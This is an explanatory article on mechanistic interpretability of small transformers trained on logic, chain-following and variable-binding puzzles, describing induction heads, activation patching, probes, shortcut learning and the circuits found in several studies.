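# Circuits for propositional logic, multi-hop inference and variable binding in small transformers

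## The three tasks and the parts of a transformer that can solve them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps the trained network uses to answer a question. Those steps are encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights, and mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover them. Some researchers in the field train a small transformer on a small puzzle of logic or reference until it answers correctly, then analyze its parts to find out how it does so.

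### Three small problems

In propositional logic, statements are true or false and rules connect them. A typical prompt in *A Implies B* (2024) gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts (A is true, B is false, D is true), then asks for the truth value of C. The solver has to write a short proof that starts with the deciding fact, so the first token of the answer should be A. To get that token right, the solver must pick the rule that ends in C, find the facts about A and B, and apply "or", which needs only one true input. The rule about D and E is a distractor, meaning that it is irrelevant to the question. It would be the only relevant rule if the prompt asked about E instead.

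Multi-hop inference chains simple rules together, and each step is a hop. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, wrote each rule as just a pair of tokens, so that "A B" means "A leads to B". With one distractor chain, a prompt might be A B, D E, B C, E F, A (commas added for readability). The last token is the query, and the correct answer is C, because A leads to B and B leads to C. A model that has only learned to find the ends of chains will guess between C and F and be right half the time. The actual prompts held five chains, so this strategy would be right one time in five. Guo and colleagues also reshuffled the labels for every prompt so that a model could not memorise a fixed link between A and C.

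In the third task, the model reads a short program, such as b=8, q=b, z=q, and must give the value of z, which is 8. Variable binding means keeping track of which value belongs to which name, and dereferencing means following the assignments from a queried name to its value. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses programs of sixteen assignments and a query, with one to four hops between the queried variable and its number. Some distractor chains branch off the queried variable's chain. The programs include long distractors so that a model can't do well by always choosing the number at the root of the longest chain.

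All of these problems need the same few operations. The network must find an item by matching a name, then move the content attached to that name to where the answer will appear. It then either repeats the lookup, using that content as the new name, or combines several things it has fetched. Chains and programs need almost nothing but repeated lookups. The logic problem needs combination, because A and B are both relevant to C. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) provides a cleaner example of combination, with prompts that assign numbers to variables and then pose a sum. If the prompt contains b=17 and ends in b+19, the network must fetch 17 before it can add.

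### What each part of the network does

At every token position a transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token (its embedding). Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer ℓ on the stream h as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

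Circuit analysis is feasible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added, so a researcher can trace a logit back to individual contributions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where what one layer writes stays until another layer removes it.

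Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head at position i turns its residual vector x into a query, q = W<sub>Q</sub>x. From the vector at every position j up to and including i it computes a key, k = W<sub>K</sub>x, and a value, v = W<sub>V</sub>x. How well the query matches each key then sets the weight on that position:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

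Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the formula applies the softmax function to the scaled scores. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix W<sub>O</sub>, and adds it to the stream at position i. Because the softmax uses an exponential, modest differences in score produce very uneven weights. If one of five positions has a scaled score of 6 and the other four have 0, the first receives about 99% of the weight, and the head in effect copies from that position. If all five scores are equal, the head takes a plain average of the five values.

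Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head has two separable parts. The matrices W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> act only together, as the QK part, which determines where the head reads. W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> likewise act only together, as the OV part, which determines what it copies. This separation causes mistakes, which Elhage and colleagues often found in real models. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK part attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV part, which depends only on "keep", raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay".

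The sum in the softmax formula stops at position i, so no position can attend to anything to its right. This restriction, called causal masking, limits where in a prompt the network can do each computation. In the logic example, the rules come before the facts. Nothing the network computes at "A or B implies C" can depend on whether A is true, so it can combine the rule with the facts only at the facts or later. In the program, the line q=b comes after b=8, so a network could fetch the 8 at that point, before any query appears, or wait until the query. Both methods would give the right answer, so only an experiment can show which one a trained model uses.

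The MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention and computes W<sub>2</sub>σ(W<sub>1</sub>x + b<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub> at each position separately. The function σ is non-linear; a common choice sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The MLP can't move information between positions, but it can combine what the heads have brought to one position in ways that a weighted average cannot. Exoo and colleagues located their model's addition in the MLP. They used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a quantity from an activation, and could recover the model's output from the vector after the MLP but not from the vector before it.

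### Why one layer of attention falls short

Heads in the first layer compute their queries and keys from the embeddings alone, which is enough for some lookups. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) consider a task where the input is a list of n bits followed by a number i, and the output is the i-th bit. Each bit's embedding also encodes its position, so the address (the part used to find an item) and the payload (the content to retrieve) are in the same vector. A small softmax layer can match the address to i and copy the payload.

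Written problems rarely put the address and the payload in the same token. In b=8, the address is b and the payload is 8, and in the pair A B, the address is A and the payload is B. A first-layer head at the final A can match the earlier A, but reading from that position only gives it another A. It needs the next token, B, whose embedding contains no information about what came before it.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single layer cannot get round this, whatever its weights, unless it grows with the input. Their task is to output whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. In the proof, Alice holds a list of bits, and Bob needs one of them and knows its position in the list. They interleave their information into one prompt, with Bob's marker placed just before the bit he needs.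 A one-layer transformer that solves the task would output that bit at the last position.

Each head's output there is a ratio of two sums, however, and Alice can add up her share of both in advance, so she needs to send Bob only those totals. With h heads of width m and p bits of numerical precision, the totals take roughly h·m·p bits. But Alice does not know which bit Bob wants, so she must send as many bits as her list contains, whatever scheme they use. Therefore h·m·p must grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

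Small one-layer transformers also cannot compute g(f(i)), a lookup whose key is the result of another lookup. Kozachinskiy and colleagues review proofs that this holds even with infinitely precise arithmetic, where "small" means that the number of parameters grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that k heads in a single layer without an MLP cannot follow k+1 hops, whatever their width or precision, so one head cannot follow two.

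These theorems concern what any setting of the weights could achieve as prompts get longer. They don't rule out a one-layer model with many heads solving short prompts of fixed length, and they don't predict what training will find. They do explain why experiments on these puzzles use at least two layers.

### An induction head on five tokens

The standard two-layer solution is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered it in small models with attention layers and no MLPs. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with the sequence A B C A B, where the right continuation is C.

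In the first layer, a previous-token head copies each token's identity into the residual stream at the next position. The third position then holds both C and a record that B preceded it. In the second layer, the induction head at the final B forms a query from B and matches it against these records rather than against the tokens themselves.

| Position | Token | Record added by the first layer | Match with the query B |
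|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

Only position 3 matches. The OV part copies the token there, which raises the logit for C. The earlier B at position 2 gets no attention, even though it is the same token as the query, because each of the head's keys encodes the token to the left of its position. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when the output of one head feeds the keys of a later one. In principle, an earlier head can also feed a later head's queries or values, but K-composition was the only significant kind of composition in the two-layer model they studied.

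The procedure does not depend on what A, B and C are. To check this, Elhage and colleagues gave their model random tokens repeated three times, which were quite unlike its training data, and the induction heads still attended to the right places.

With small changes, the same mechanism works for the puzzles. In the model that Exoo and colleagues trained, the position of each number stores the variable written just before it, and the second layer matches on that record. The first layer of the model in Guo and colleagues attaches A to B and B to C in the same way, and each later layer can then take one hop.

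Researchers cannot infer which components carry out an algorithm from the algorithm alone, because trained networks do not always use the standard circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer and found that it did the usual matching and copying, but that the signals for queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP, which an induction head does not need.

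### Circuits, and the case for small models

The previous-token head, the induction head, and the path from the output of one to the keys of the other form a circuit, which is a set of model components, with the information flow between them, that produces a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes this measurable: if the circuit is kept intact and the rest of the network is disturbed in a specified way, the model should retain a substantial fraction of its performance. That fraction varies. Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually account for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and that few are sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

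Researchers use a probe to test whether an activation contains some piece of information. They use activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one from a different prompt, to test whether the output depends on that activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are candidate units finer than an attention head, and researchers don't have to name them beforehand.

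Small models make this easier because they have few heads to inspect. The two-hop model has three layers with one head each. The variable-binding model has 96 heads, which is still few enough to patch one at a time. Guo and colleagues trained their own model partly because a two-hop circuit in a large language model would involve too many interconnected heads to yield much insight.

The other advantage of an algorithmic task is that researchers can check a proposed circuit against an algorithm they already know, as *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (Grigsby, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes. This narrows the possible explanations but doesn't always settle which is right. The same paper describes how one team identified an algorithm in networks trained to multiply elements of a group, and a second team revisited the question and argued for a different one. However,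 *A Implies B* reports that three-layer models trained on the logic task mix steps that larger pretrained models keep separate, so a circuit found in a small model is at best a hypothesis about a large one.

This research concerns which mechanisms small transformers learn for choosing a rule, following a chain and dereferencing a variable, and whether sparse features add anything to what researchers learn by inspecting and patching heads. Sparse features might help because a single head can have more than one function. In the model of Wu and colleagues, one head takes part in both the second and the third hop, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could conceivably separate the two functions. But Barez and colleagues describe SAE features from attention layers that correspond to behaviour researchers had already attributed to induction heads, and such features add nothing if they only identify known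 heads again.

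## Setting up the task and measuring what each component does

Training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model computes them. If a simple count over the prompt predicts the answer, a small transformer may learn to count, and a researcher looking for a logic circuit will be analysing the counting procedure instead. The first step is therefore to write a prompt generator that prevents such shortcuts.

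### Shortcuts in the generated problems

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, trained models to give the value of every variable in shuffled chains of signed assignments, such as a=+1; d=-c; b=-a; c=b. The intended method is to work along the chain from a, which gives b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. A quicker way to get d is to count the minus signs in the prompt, since the last variable in the chain is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. The last variable can be identified without following the chain because it appears only once.

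On chains of twelve variables, models trained from random weights learned the last variable before almost all the others, which would be surprising if they were working along the chain. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues suspected that the models were counting minus signs. They showed that this shortcut is harmful, though they did not look for the heads that might carry it out. They trained one group of models on the first five variables and the last one, and another group on only the first five. The first group did worse on later variables that neither group had trained on, despite having more information. The shortcut fails if a prompt repeats a clause or contains a second chain, because the total number of minus signs then no longer gives the answer.

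The models were BERT, an early transformer in which every position can attend to every other, and ALBERT, a variant that uses the same weights in every layer. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) tested them again on shorter chains. BERT reached 100% on the fourth variable, the last in its training chains, but stayed near chance on the fifth and sixth, while ALBERT generalised. In small versions with one head per layer, BERT's later layers concentrated their attention on a single token of the first clause, while ALBERT's attended mostly to the preceding clause. ALBERT's pattern looks like a loop along the chain, but Redman and colleagues caution that attention patterns alone don't establish one.

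*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether BERT can learn propositional logic from examples. Each prompt listed facts and "if" rules and asked whether a given statement followed, which took up to six steps to work out. The researchers constructed by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves every such problem, so the model has enough capacity for the task. They then generated training problems in two ways. Rule-priority sampling draws facts and rules at random and computes the answer. Label-priority sampling first makes each statement true or false and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the space, so a model that had learned the logic should do well on both. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, by the number of steps a problem needs.

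| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this. A small change to the label-priority sampler still lowered accuracy on six-step problems from 95.6% to 55.2%.

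One of the cues BERT used was the number of rules. An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so prompts with more rules have more "true" answers. Among rule-priority problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" 92.7% of the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues discarded examples until half the answers were "true" for every number of rules up to 80. A model trained on the remaining examples scored 68.1% instead of 57.3% on six-step label-priority problems. But they had to generate ten times as many problems to have enough left over. Nobody can balance every cue this way in a large random space of problems, because the number of problems to generate multiplies when cues combine. To balance just the problems with 15 facts, they would have to generate at least 5.5 times as many. That rises to 20 times as many if those problems must also have a certain average rule length, and to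 55.6 times as many if they must have exactly 58 rules as well.

Later designs instead use a small template and require an answer that a model can't infer from such counts. In the small-model experiments of *A Implies B*, every prompt has the same number of rules and facts, in random order, with names drawn from a pool of 80. The answer starts with the name of a fact, so the model can't succeed by guessing "true". In the version for pretrained models, the fact about the distractor rule is always true. If A and D are both true, only the query determines which should come first in the proof.

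Wu and colleagues added long distractors after models had solved simpler versions of the programs using surface patterns. Their final generator extends existing chains with a probability proportional to the cube of their length, which produces several long chains per program. Given chains of length 1, 2 and 3, it extends the longest 27 times out of 36. The generator also discards programs until all four depths are equally common. To rule out memorisation, they trained a second model without 10% of the pairings of variable and number, and it reached about the same test accuracy.

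Even this generator left a regularity in its problems, since long chains tend to start on the first line, and the model learned to exploit it. A test set from the same generator has the same regularity, so we can learn little from a high score on it about how the model gets its answers. Problems from a different generator, or of a different length, are a much better test.

### Choosing the model

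The usual advice is to study the smallest model that solves the task, because it has few heads to inspect and the least room for redundant copies of a function. *A Implies B* trained models of several sizes on a longer version of its problem, with rules such as "K implies D", "V implies E" and "D or E implies A", and counted an answer as correct only if every token matched. The smallest model to reach 100% had three layers and three heads per layer. With two heads per layer, training usually ended above 97% but sometimes failed altogether.

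Taken alone, this advice can select a model that relies on a shortcut. Redman and colleagues found that a two-layer BERT with enough heads did well on the chain length it was trained on, but BERT models generally failed on longer chains. ALBERT needed at least four layers for the training length and six to handle an extra variable. Tests of whether a model solves the task should therefore include problems unlike the training data.

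The three-layer model in *A Implies B* has nine attention heads and no MLPs, which leaves little besides the heads to explain. Apart from normalisation, each head's output is a weighted sum of linear functions of its inputs, so where it attends and what it copies describe it almost completely. However, this model has to evaluate "or" with attention, while an ordinary transformer could do it in an MLP, so a circuit found in one may not exist in the other.

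How much this matters depends on the task. When the same researchers patched Gemma-2-9B, a pretrained model with nine billion parameters, on the shorter logic problem, most of its MLPs scored below 0.1, where 1 means a complete change of answer. The exception was the first MLP, which they regard as part of the embedding. Leaving out the MLPs may therefore matter little for logic, but it would remove the component where Exoo and colleagues located addition.

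### Choosing the token

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. In the proof "A is true. A or B implies C; C True", the model has done much of the work once it has written the first A. It can then look up A's truth value, copy the rule, and use what it has written to reach the conclusion. But to write that first A, it must find the rule, find the facts and apply "or" in a single pass through its layers. *A Implies B* therefore concentrates on the first token. When pretrained models got an "or" problem wrong, their first token was always wrong.

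This only works if the proof is minimal. If the model could restate the rule first, it would find the rule before the token of interest, and a researcher studying how it chooses the fact would miss that search. In the longer problem, the first token requires even more reasoning. If the query is A and K is true, the proof starts with K, which is two rules back from A.

Each problem must also have only one right answer. If A and B are both true, a proof of C can start with either, so a preference for one doesn't show whether the model reasoned correctly. For most comparisons, one of the two facts should therefore be true and the other false.

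### Prompt pairs that differ in one respect

Activation patching takes activations from a second prompt, called the counterfactual, and the choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can find. The first four pairs below start from the prompt with the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts that A and D are true and B is false, and the query C. The last pair starts from the program b=8, q=b, z=q with the query z.

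| What changes | Correct answer | Step that the pair isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Query: C becomes E | A becomes D | Everything that depends on the query |
| Truth values: A becomes false, B true | A becomes B | Reading and evaluating the facts |
| Operator: "or" becomes "and" | A becomes B | Applying the operator |
| Order of the two rules | A in both | Finding where the relevant rule is |
| Root value: b=8 becomes b=3 | 8 becomes 3 | Carrying the value to the answer |

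Changing the query affects the whole chain of steps, so it is a good way to find candidate components. But under causal masking, all activations before the query are identical in the two runs. If the network combined the facts with the rules before the query, swapping those activations would change nothing, and the experiment would miss that step. The pairs that change the facts or the operator do not have this problem.

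The root-value pair, which Wu and colleagues use, has a different limit. The variable names are the same in both runs, so a head that only matches names can behave identically in each. The pair is therefore useful for tracing the payload (the number) but much less informative about the address.

Both prompts need the same number of tokens. Otherwise position 12 might hold a fact in one prompt and a full stop in the other, and swapping their activations would make no sense. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches only pairs of equal length and drops the rest. Puzzles easily meet this requirement when each name is one token.

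An older method adds random noise to the activations. Wu and colleagues preferred to use a counterfactual program because it predicts a particular new answer. If patching a component changes the answer from 8 to 3, the component was carrying the number, whereas noise that spoils the answer shows only that the component mattered.

### From logits to a score

The experiment takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the original ("clean") prompt, then on the counterfactual while saving its activations, and then on the clean prompt again with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. Everything downstream of the replacement is computed as usual. To compare the runs, let y be the right answer to the clean prompt and y′ the right answer to the counterfactual. The logit difference is

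$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y').$$

It is positive when the model prefers the clean answer. The patching score is the fraction of the distance between the two unpatched runs that the patch covers:

$$S = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the counterfactual, and +1 after patching one head. The patch has moved it by 3 out of a possible 8, so the score is 3/8. A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the whole prompt. *A Implies B* uses this score but reverses the sign of the logit difference, which doesn't change the result. It averages the logit differences over 60 prompt pairs before dividing.

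A score can also fall below 0 if patching a component makes the model favour the clean answer more than before. Such a component normally works against the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can detect these components.

In the example, the clean answer still has the higher logit after the patch, so a measure that only counts changed answers would give this head a zero. Probabilities are also misleading. If y and y′ were the only options, moving the logit difference from +4 to +1 would reduce the probability of y from 98% to 73%, and moving it from +1 to −2 would reduce it from 73% to 12%. The second head patched would look more than twice as important as the first, although each had moved the logit difference by 3. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore advises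 including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits. The logit difference, however, ignores all other tokens. Both logits could fall so far that a third answer ranks highest, which checking the patched model's output would reveal.

### Patching queries, keys and values separately

Patching a head's whole output shows that the head matters, but not whether it read from a different position or copied different content from the same position. A head computes its query, keys and values separately, so a researcher can replace one and leave the other two alone.

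If patching a head's query has a large effect, what the head looks for depends on the difference between the prompts. If patching the keys has a large effect, the difference lies in what the query is matched against at earlier positions. Patching the values leaves the attention weights unchanged and changes only the content the head moves. *A Implies B* describes a head in Gemma-2-9B for which patching the values has a large effect and patching the queries or keys has little. The head attends mainly to the query token in both prompts and passes on what earlier heads have stored there.

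The rule-order pair is most useful for patching keys. In "A or B implies C. D implies E." the ninth token is E, and swapping the rules makes it C. If we run the original prompt with the query C but take the keys in the rules from the swapped prompt, a head that finds the relevant rule by matching C will attend to the ninth token, where the values still belong to "D implies E", and fetch the wrong rule. The output should shift from A towards D, even though A is the right answer to both prompts. A head that doesn't search the rules should hardly be affected.

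Some pretrained models complicate patching by sharing keys and values between heads. In Mistral-7B, another model in the study, each key serves four heads, so patching a key affects all four. Patching one head's output can also understate its role if the others in its group do the same job. When the researchers patched whole groups, they found relevant heads that had scored low when patched individually.

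### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying a counterfactual activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while copying a clean activation into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* stresses that these tests can give different results. If two heads deliver the same information and either is enough, replacing one in the clean run changes nothing, so neither appears necessary, but restoring one in the counterfactual run brings back the answer. If the answer needs both heads, replacing either one breaks it, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

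The direction of patching also changes the calculated fraction. If the patched value of +1 in the example had come from restoring a head in the counterfactual run, the logit difference would have risen by 5 from −4, so the head would have restored 5/8 of the effect.

When no counterfactual prompt is available, a researcher can set an activation to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, treats zeroing as a fallback for this case. Later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training, so the damage may reflect the unusual input more than the loss of the component.

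Researchers can test whether a whole circuit is sufficient by fixing every head outside it at its counterfactual value and running the heads inside it on the clean prompt. *A Implies B* reports that a circuit of 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B retained 94% of the clean logit difference. The baseline is −100%, because the model confidently gives the counterfactual answer when every head is fixed.

That baseline affects how to interpret the other results. The researchers removed each of four groups of heads from the circuit in turn and concluded that the effect became almost trivial every time. For three groups, the logit difference turned negative, reaching between −40% and −111% of its clean value. But without the heads that process facts, it was +17%, which is 58% of the way from −100% to +100%, and the model still slightly preferred the right answer on average. These heads contribute a great deal,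 but the result doesn't show that the circuit fails without them.

Whether a circuit counts as sufficient also depends on which components the test leaves running. This test left the MLPs free to compute throughout, on the reasoning that they don't move information between positions. The prompts differed only in the query, so both runs contained the same processed rules and facts. The test therefore supports a claim about the heads that respond to the query, but it does not test how the lower layers processed the rules and facts.

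### What a probe can show

A successful linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful patch. The residual stream at a token usually still contains that token's embedding, so a probe can identify the token whether or not any later component uses that information.

Probes are good for showing when information becomes available. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues trained one for each layer to predict the value of each variable. In ALBERT, the layer at which the probes could read a variable's value rose fairly steadily with the variable's place in the chain, as expected if each layer takes a step. In BERT the pattern was less regular. The ALBERT pattern is better evidence of a loop than accuracy alone, though it doesn't identify the heads that carry out the loop.

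A probe is more convincing with a control. In the three-layer model of *A Implies B*, a probe on the third layer's input at the query position identified the first token of the proof with over 97% accuracy when the query concerned the chain without an "and" or "or". The same kind of probe at the same position reached only about 27% when the query concerned the chain with the operator. This suggests that the first two layers solve the chain without the operator but not the chain with it. The second probe scored about 94% on its training examples, so it would have looked successful without fresh test examples. Showing that the third layer uses the answer for the simpler chain still requires an intervention.

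It is just as easy to read too much into a failed probe. Wu and colleagues tried to recover the current value of all 26 possible variables from the vector at the end of each line. At the best layer, their probes got 30.87% of the assigned values and 8.90% of the complete states right, though the model answers over 99.9% of test questions correctly. But when they patched activations along the queried chain, they could often make the model output the new number. The value was represented at positions along that chain, while the probes tested for a complete table of variables in a single vector. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model routes the bindings it needs and doesn't keep such a table.

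## Propositional logic: how small models pick the rule and evaluate it

The three-layer model in *A Implies B* has no MLPs, so it must handle "and" and "or" with attention alone. (The December 2024 version analyzes this model in the main text, and later versions do so in an appendix.) The model must find the right rule for the query and then evaluate it. The evidence for the first step is stronger than for the second.

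### A switch between two chains

Every prompt contains an operator chain and a linear chain. The operator chain might be "K implies D", "V implies E" and "D or E implies A", and the linear chain might be "P implies T" and "T implies S". Three facts give the truth values of K, V and P. The prompt ends with the query, which is A or S, and a marker after which the answer starts. If K and P are true and V is false, the answer to query A starts with K, and the answer to query S starts with P. The researchers trained the model on two million such problems, 80% of which asked about the operator chain.

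The model produces the first token of its answer at the marker. When the query is about the linear chain, the three heads of layer 3 put over 90% of their attention on the query token, on average. When the query is about the operator chain, they put less than 5% there and read from the rules and facts instead. Layer 3 therefore works in two ways, and something in the earlier layers must determine which.

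The researchers traced the difference to a direction in layer 2's output at the query position. They estimated this routing direction by averaging that output over 1,000 prompts about the linear chain. Variable names change from prompt to prompt, so averaging mostly cancels their effects and keeps what the prompts have in common. Because the direction is at the query position, it probably acts through the keys, so that layer 3 attends to a query token whose key contains the direction and largely ignores one whose key lacks it.

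If that is right, subtracting or adding the direction should switch layer 3 between its two ways of working. The researchers tested each change on 500 prompts. Subtracting the direction in prompts about the linear chain made the model consistently give the first token of the operator chain's answer. In the example, it would answer K even though the query is still S. Adding the direction in prompts about the operator chain moved over 95% of layer 3's attention to the query token, as expected, but over 90% of the answers were not the correct start of the linear chain.

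The asymmetry makes sense if the direction controls where layer 3 reads but doesn't carry the answer. As the probes at the query position suggested, the first two layers solve the linear chain when the query is about it, so layer 3 only has to copy the answer from there. When the query is about the operator chain, the earlier layers don't seem to compute the linear chain's answer. Probes for that answer at every layer and every position from the query to the marker reached at most 32.7%, about the same as picking at random from the three variables in the facts. Adding the direction therefore makes layer 3 read from a position that doesn't contain the answer.

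Subtracting it works because layer 3 computes the operator chain's answer from the rules and facts, so it doesn't need a stored one. The prompt contains those rules and facts whichever chain the query is about.

The subtraction result also suggests that layer 3 solves the operator chain when the signal for the linear chain is absent, without using the query's name. After the subtraction, the query is still S, but the model answers as if it were A, the variable the operator chain ends in. The absence of the signal is enough to pick the rule because every prompt has exactly one operator chain. The earlier layers must still use the name to recognise a linear query and trace it back from S through T to P. A prompt with two operator chains would require the model to search for the rule that ends in the query variable, and nothing in the circuit described so far would do that.

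### Evaluating "or" without an MLP

At the marker, the first two layers supply the operator and a partial answer. A probe on the residual stream there distinguished "and" from "or" with over 95% accuracy after layer 1 and over 98% after layer 2. A second probe, trained on layer 2's residual stream to predict the first token of the answer, always predicted a variable that the facts make true for "or" problems and one that they make false for "and" problems. This is the right truth value, since one true input settles an "or" and one false input settles an "and", but the variable may belong to the wrong chain.

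Layer 3 resolves this. Two of its heads attend mainly to the rules, and a probe on their combined output recovers both starting variables of the operator chain with over 98% accuracy. The remaining head is the only one that attends much to the facts. A probe on the layer's output gives a correct first token every time.

Here is how the example would go through the layers, with the query A, K and P true, and V false:

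| Variable | Fact | Has the truth value that settles "or" (layers 1 and 2) | Starts the operator chain (layer 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | true | yes | yes |
| V | false | no | yes |
| P | true | yes | no |

Only K meets both conditions, so the proof starts with K. If the rule were "D and E implies A", the third column would favour only V, so the proof would start with V.

The researchers suggest that layer 3 performs a matching operation of this kind, but say that their evidence doesn't fully establish it. Strict matching can't be the whole explanation, because the model also gets the right answer when no variable meets both conditions. This happens when K and V are both false and P is true. "Or" then favours only P, which isn't in the operator chain, and the correct proof starts with K or V.

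A simple points system would cover both cases. Each variable would get two points for starting the operator chain and one for having the right truth value. In the original example, K gets 3, V gets 2 and P gets 1. If K and V are both false, they get 2 each and P still gets 1. Attention heads can implement such a system because they all add to the same residual stream, and the model outputs the token with the highest total. This scheme fits the probe results, though other schemes may fit them too.

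Attention can favour true facts under "or" and false facts under "and" because an attention score is a product of a query and a key. Adding separate contributions from the operator and the truth value can't produce this pattern, since whether a fact is favoured depends on the two jointly. Let o be +1 for "or" and −1 for "and", and let t be +1 for a true fact and −1 for a false one. A head whose query contains o and whose keys contain t can compute a score proportional to o·t, which is positive for exactly the facts worth copying. The head's OV part can then copy the variable's name. This mechanism would require the operator to be available one layer before the partial answer, which is consistent with the probes.

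To check that layer 3 uses what the earlier layers store at the marker, the researchers replaced layer 2's residual stream there with the one from a prompt that differed only in having the opposite operator. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 71%. Even a patch that completely swapped the operator would leave accuracy at about 50%, because the two operators require different first tokens only when exactly one of K and V is true, which happens half the time if truth values are random. The actual patch produced 29 of those 50 percentage points. So layer 3 depends on the information at the marker, but it probably also gets some information about the operator elsewhere, perhaps from the rules it reads.

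This patch is the main causal evidence about how the model evaluates the operator. The rest of the evidence comes from probes and attention patterns. The routing claim has better support, because subtracting one vector makes the model switch from correctly answering one question to correctly answering another.

### A 2-SAT solver that tests assignments

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) analysed a model that evaluates logic in an MLP. The task is 2-SAT. Given a formula made of clauses such as (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), the model must decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 possible assignments.

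The model has two layers, with one attention head in the first and four in the second, and each layer has an MLP with 512 neurons. Palumbo and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million formulas, half of them satisfiable, and it reached 99.76% accuracy on new ones. It reads a formula from left to right and, at a final colon, predicts whether the formula is satisfiable.

The first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, the head attends mostly to that variable and the one before it, so this position represents the whole clause. As well as examining typical attention patterns, Palumbo and colleagues calculated from the weights the least attention a clause could receive. For every clause after the first, most of the attention stays within the clause, whatever the formula. In the first clause, some of it may go to the opening bracket, which contains no useful information. In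 the second layer, the heads at the colon read from the ten positions that represent clauses.

Attention patterns don't show how the model then evaluates the formula. The second layer's direct attention contribution to the "satisfiable" logit is always negative and nearly constant, so a verdict of "satisfiable" must come from the MLP. Only 34 of the MLP's 512 neurons have a significant effect on the verdict, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". A typical one is much more active for formulas that a particular assignment satisfies. Together these neurons work roughly like a truth table. They test the formula on different assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any test succeeds.

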